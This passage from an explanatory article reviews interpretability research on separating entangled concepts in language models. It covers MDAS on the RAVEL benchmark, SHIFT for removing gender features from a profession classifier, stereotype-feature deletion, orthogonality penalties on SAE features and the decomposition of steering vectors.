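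A method that changed nothing would still get an overall score close to 50%. Its cause score would be near zero and its isolate score near 100%, because the benchmark mostly keeps facts that the model already gets right.

Huang and colleagues' best method builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directly on such swaps. DAS starts with a set of k perpendicular directions, makes the swap for many pairs of entities, and adjusts the directions so that the desired answer becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed. But DAS rewards only the change in the target attribute, so nothing prevents the country subspace from including language. The multi-task version, MDAS, adds a second term:

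loss = L(target attribute changes) + average of L(other attribute stays the same)

Each L is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the desired answer. For the country subspace, the first term falls as "Japan" becomes more likely, and the second is low if "French" stays likely when the prompt asks about language.

These are the overall scores for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on entities and prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

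| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Main directions of variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Features that predict the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | The subspace RLACE would erase | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | Individual neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | Individual neurons | 53.7% | 53.9% |
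| DAS | A learned subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | A learned subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE and the adversarial probe did about as well as making no change. The SAE result may understate what SAEs can do, since Huang and colleagues trained small SAEs on 100,000 sentences per entity type, and the SAEs' reconstruction errors also affect the edited activation. MDAS clearly did best, but its score was still far from perfect.

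### Which attributes stayed entangled

With DAS, changing almost any attribute of a city also changed its continent and time zone. MDAS largely avoided these side effects and could also change language and continent separately. But it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on attribute labels or desired answers had trouble with these pairs.

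Country and language are strongly correlated, and a model could reasonably infer a city's language from its country. That would be downstream coupling, which no choice of country subspace at that layer could prevent. Correlation is a less convincing explanation for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues chose as a weakly correlated pair. But both are given in degrees, so the model may use some of the same mechanisms to produce them.

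For other pairs, a low isolate score may not be a fault. Being in Japan implies being in Asia, so an edit that moves Paris to Japan should also change its continent. But the benchmark counts that change as a failure, and MDAS is trained to avoid it. Country and continent are not causally separable by Park and colleagues' criterion, but country and language are, because a French-speaking city in Japan is conceivable.

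How well attributes separate also depends on the layer. For the country subspace, the isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Before layer 8, the subspaces MDAS found did not work on new cities. Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of each entity's name, one layer at a time, so the model may separate some attributes in places they did not search.

### Deleting gender features from a profession classifier

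MDAS learns from examples in which the attributes vary separately, but sometimes none are available. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses *Bias in Bios* to create an extreme case, in which every training biography describes either a male professor or a female nurse. Since gender predicts the label perfectly, the labels don't determine whether the classifier should learn gender or profession.

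Their method, SHIFT, has a person make that decision:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations.
2. Find the SAE features that most affect its answers, by estimating what would happen if each were set to zero.
3. Look at texts on which each feature is active, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still at zero.

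The researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant for Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table below, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer agrees with the person's gender, which should be 50%, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

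| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT alone | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
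| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers mostly predicted gender. After SHIFT and retraining, they were nearly as good as classifiers trained on balanced data, although the biographies used for retraining were as biased as before. In Gemma, deleting the features also removed some information about profession, and retraining made up for the loss.

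This result is consistent with the limit on unlabelled data, because the biased biographies could not have led to the right classifier without two other sources of information. The SAE had learned from a wide range of text, in which gender and profession can vary separately, and a person who knew that gender was irrelevant chose which features to delete.

But passing this test may not show that SAEs can separate abstract concepts, because biographies mention gender mainly through single words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and features that detect those words would be enough to pass. Critics have shown that most of SHIFT's benefit in Pythia-70M remains if they delete only features at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined each token with its context. They also got a nearly unbiased classifier without any SAE, by deleting gendered words from the training biographies.

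Deleting such words worked less well in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test with 28 professions, where errors remained clearly correlated with gender. A classifier that can't use pronouns can still easily tell professors from nurses by the rest of their biographies. A harder test would use a concept that no short list of words expresses, such as whether an answer is correct or merely agrees with the user.

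Marks and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which classifies biographies by how similar the model's activations are to vectors for a set of named concepts. In Gemma, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, so SHIFT's advantage was only about six points. In Pythia, it reached 67.7%, compared with 89.0% for SHIFT after retraining.

### Recognising gender without stereotyping

Unlike a profession classifier, a language model often needs information about gender. It should recognise that "Maria" is usually a woman's name without assuming that a nurse is a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether stereotypes can be removed while preserving the ability to recognise the gender associated with a name.

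They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions, and asked it to write one of several labels next to each. For names, the labels were genders or races, and the correct answer came from a dataset of 400 names. For 41 professions, the labels were genders, races or levels of education. A profession has no correct gender or race, so Shan and Mueller measured how unevenly the model assigned these labels:

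KL = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c))

Here P(c) is the share of answers that use label c, and R(c) is the share that should. For gender and race, R was the same for every label. A model that labels a profession female 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that divides its answers evenly scores 0. For education, R came from American employment statistics, because professions differ in the education they require.

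Shan and Mueller set up to 100 SAE features per layer to zero. They mainly chose either features that strongly affect the probability of the model's answer (attribution) or features whose activity goes together with a label (correlation). They also tried using only the features found by both methods, and only those found by attribution but not by correlation.

Before any edit, the model got 87.3% of genders and 94.9% of races right when it wrote the label after the name. These were some of the effects of deleting features:

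| Features deleted | Change in name accuracy | Change in stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race from names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race from professions, by correlation | −14.5% | Minimal improvement |

For race, using the overlap between the two sets kept name accuracy intact but could increase stereotyping by more than 95%.

The attribution results suggest that stereotypes can be reduced without much loss of recognition, but about 94% of the measured gender stereotyping remained. The improvement came from a few professions, such as cook and chief executive, and gender stereotyping did not change for most others. Racial stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs but increased for janitors and carpenters.

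Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognising race. The results better fit a weaker conclusion, that the two abilities share features but differ in how easily deleting features disrupts them. The deleted features came from the name task, so they presumably help the model recognise gender or race. Recognition may have survived because names provide strong evidence and the model has other features that serve the same function, while its weaker associations with professions changed more easily.

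In the education task, deleting the attribution features reduced gender stereotyping by 9.7% and race stereotyping by 9.4%, but it also moved the model's answers 75.5% further from the employment statistics. The model increasingly answered "Bachelor's degree" whatever the profession, and for teachers it gave no other answer. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". When the model loses information it needs to tell professions apart, it falls back on a common answer, which is itself biased for most professions.

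The correlation features had the opposite effect. Deleting them brought the education answers 30.7% closer to the statistics and reduced gender stereotyping by 4%, but increased race stereotyping by 3%. A developer would therefore have to choose features separately for each type of bias and check the other types after each edit.

### Making SAE features more perpendicular

The next two proposals, both from 2026, try to get directions with fewer side effects in the first place. Miller and colleagues start from geometric overlap and the cross-talk it causes. They assume that later layers read each concept along its own feature's direction. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, they prove that the average squared overlap between features limits how far an edit can make the model's output differ from the intended one. They therefore add a penalty on overlap to the SAE's training:

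loss = |ĥ − h| / |h| + λ · Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of two features, the sum runs over all pairs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The SAE has too many features (65,536) for all of them to be perpendicular, so the penalty only pushes them closer to perpendicular.

They trained four versions, with λ at 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and inserted each into the middle of Gemma-2-2B, so everything the later layers received passed through the SAE. They then froze the directions and fine-tuned the language model on math problems. All four versions had about the same accuracy on a standard set of school-level problems.

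The editing test used features for 12 male first names, replacing one name's feature with another's while the model solved 30 problems about men, for a total of 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well. In one example, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, but it still correctly calculated that he wrote 624 pages a year.

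The evidence on side effects is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer's wording survived the edit in the same order. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% survived, compared with 76.3% without a penalty, and the confidence intervals overlap. Less survived with the two weaker penalties (74.6% and 73.0%) than with none. A second measure, which compared the SAE features active before and after the edit, showed the same pattern, but with a clearer advantage for the strongest penalty.

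Miller and colleagues acknowledge that names are also an easy case, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on who is doing it. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would help with two concepts that training has linked, such as gender and profession.

### Splitting one steering vector into parts

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) starts from a vector that already mixes several concepts. One example is the difference between the mean activations on medical Q&A and on general instructions. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with this vector made it write about topics as varied as immune signalling, mouse models and fuel consumption in heavy traffic.

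Instead of averaging first, they keep the individual differences:

1. Match each activation from the medical text to the most similar one from the general text.
2. Subtract the matched activation, which gives one small steering vector per match.
3. Train an SAE with only 16 features on these vectors, about four of them active at a time.
4. Steer with each feature's direction, and have a language model describe what changed.
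5. Have language models discard the directions that are irrelevant, unreliable or too similar to another.

In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this left four directions: cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases.

The matching step may account for much of the separation. In the toy model, the man whose activation is most similar to a female nurse's is a male nurse, and the closest match for a female surgeon is a male surgeon. The difference is 2u in both cases, so averaging the differences gives the gender direction without the 1.6v term that contaminated the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Matching in effect supplies the paired examples that unlabelled data lack. It would fail if there were no male nurses, because every female nurse would then be paired with a male surgeon.

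Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each direction's effect was. They steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and calculated how similar these concepts were to one another. Across two models and two layers of each, the average similarity for the medical data was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the parts. For vectors representing the difference between unsafe and safe replies, the parts were more consistent in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the original vector was already about a single topic and scored 0.50, while the parts averaged 0.44. Removing one unwanted part from a combined vector changed the vector's effect, mainly at the earlier layer.

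These tests show that each part has a recognisable main effect, but they don't rule out other effects. A direction that consistently produces text about disease could also consistently make the model more cautious. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the parts differ in behaviour, not that their directions are perpendicular. Their filtering also favours distinct parts. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors showed that filtering accounted for some of the gain in consistency, but the SAE still did better in most settings.

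### Is the separation already in the model?

Miller and colleagues changed Gemma, so their results cannot show that the original model already had separate features. The SAE's features overlapped the most without the penalty, and the language model then adapted to whichever directions it was given. This is a success for a developer who wants a model that is easier to control, since separating the features caused little or no loss of mathematical accuracy. It would not help a researcher who wants to know how the original model relates gender to competence.

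The other editing methods leave the language model's weights alone, but their search can still make attributes look separate when they aren't. MDAS can adjust as many as 2,048 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and its training rewards any swap that produces the desired answers. Such a swap might work by a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues assume that the methods they compare reflect how the model works, and so prefer the one that separates attributes best. Their tests on new entities and prompts give this assumption some support, because a subspace that fit only the training cities would fail on others. But MDAS scored 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new prompts, so some of its success may depend on the entities having appeared in its training data.

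SAEs raise a different problem because the same activations can be described with different sets of features. Miller and colleagues cite findings that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features, and that some features can be broken down into others. Goyal and colleagues mention an "Einstein" feature that splits into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The single feature and its three parts are both valid descriptions, but they allow different edits.

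Low overlap between feature directions can make the description of an activation unique. Suppose a dictionary contains the perpendicular directions a for "female" and b for "nurse", and also (a + b)/√2 for "female nurse". The activation a + b can then be described either as "female" plus "nurse" or as "female nurse" alone. The third direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, so a strong enough penalty on overlap would remove it. Removing it is useful for editing gender, but doesn't prove that the model treats "female nurse" as two concepts rather than one. The same penalty would push the direction for "mammal" away from the one for "animal", although their overlap reflects what the words mean.

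All of these methods therefore need someone to choose which concepts should be separate, whether through labels, a penalty or a judgement about relevance. Whether those concepts can then be edited separately depends on the model. In *RAVEL*, five methods with different training objectives all struggled to separate country from language, so a flaw in any single method is unlikely to explain the failures. However, all five searched the same token position in the same model, and may have failed for a reason specific to that setup. A similar experiment could test gender and profession by swapping only the gender part between two people's activations, with the model's weights fixed, and checking whether the model still gives each person's original profession. The Nobel laureates in *RAVEL* would suit this test because the benchmark records both their gender and their field.
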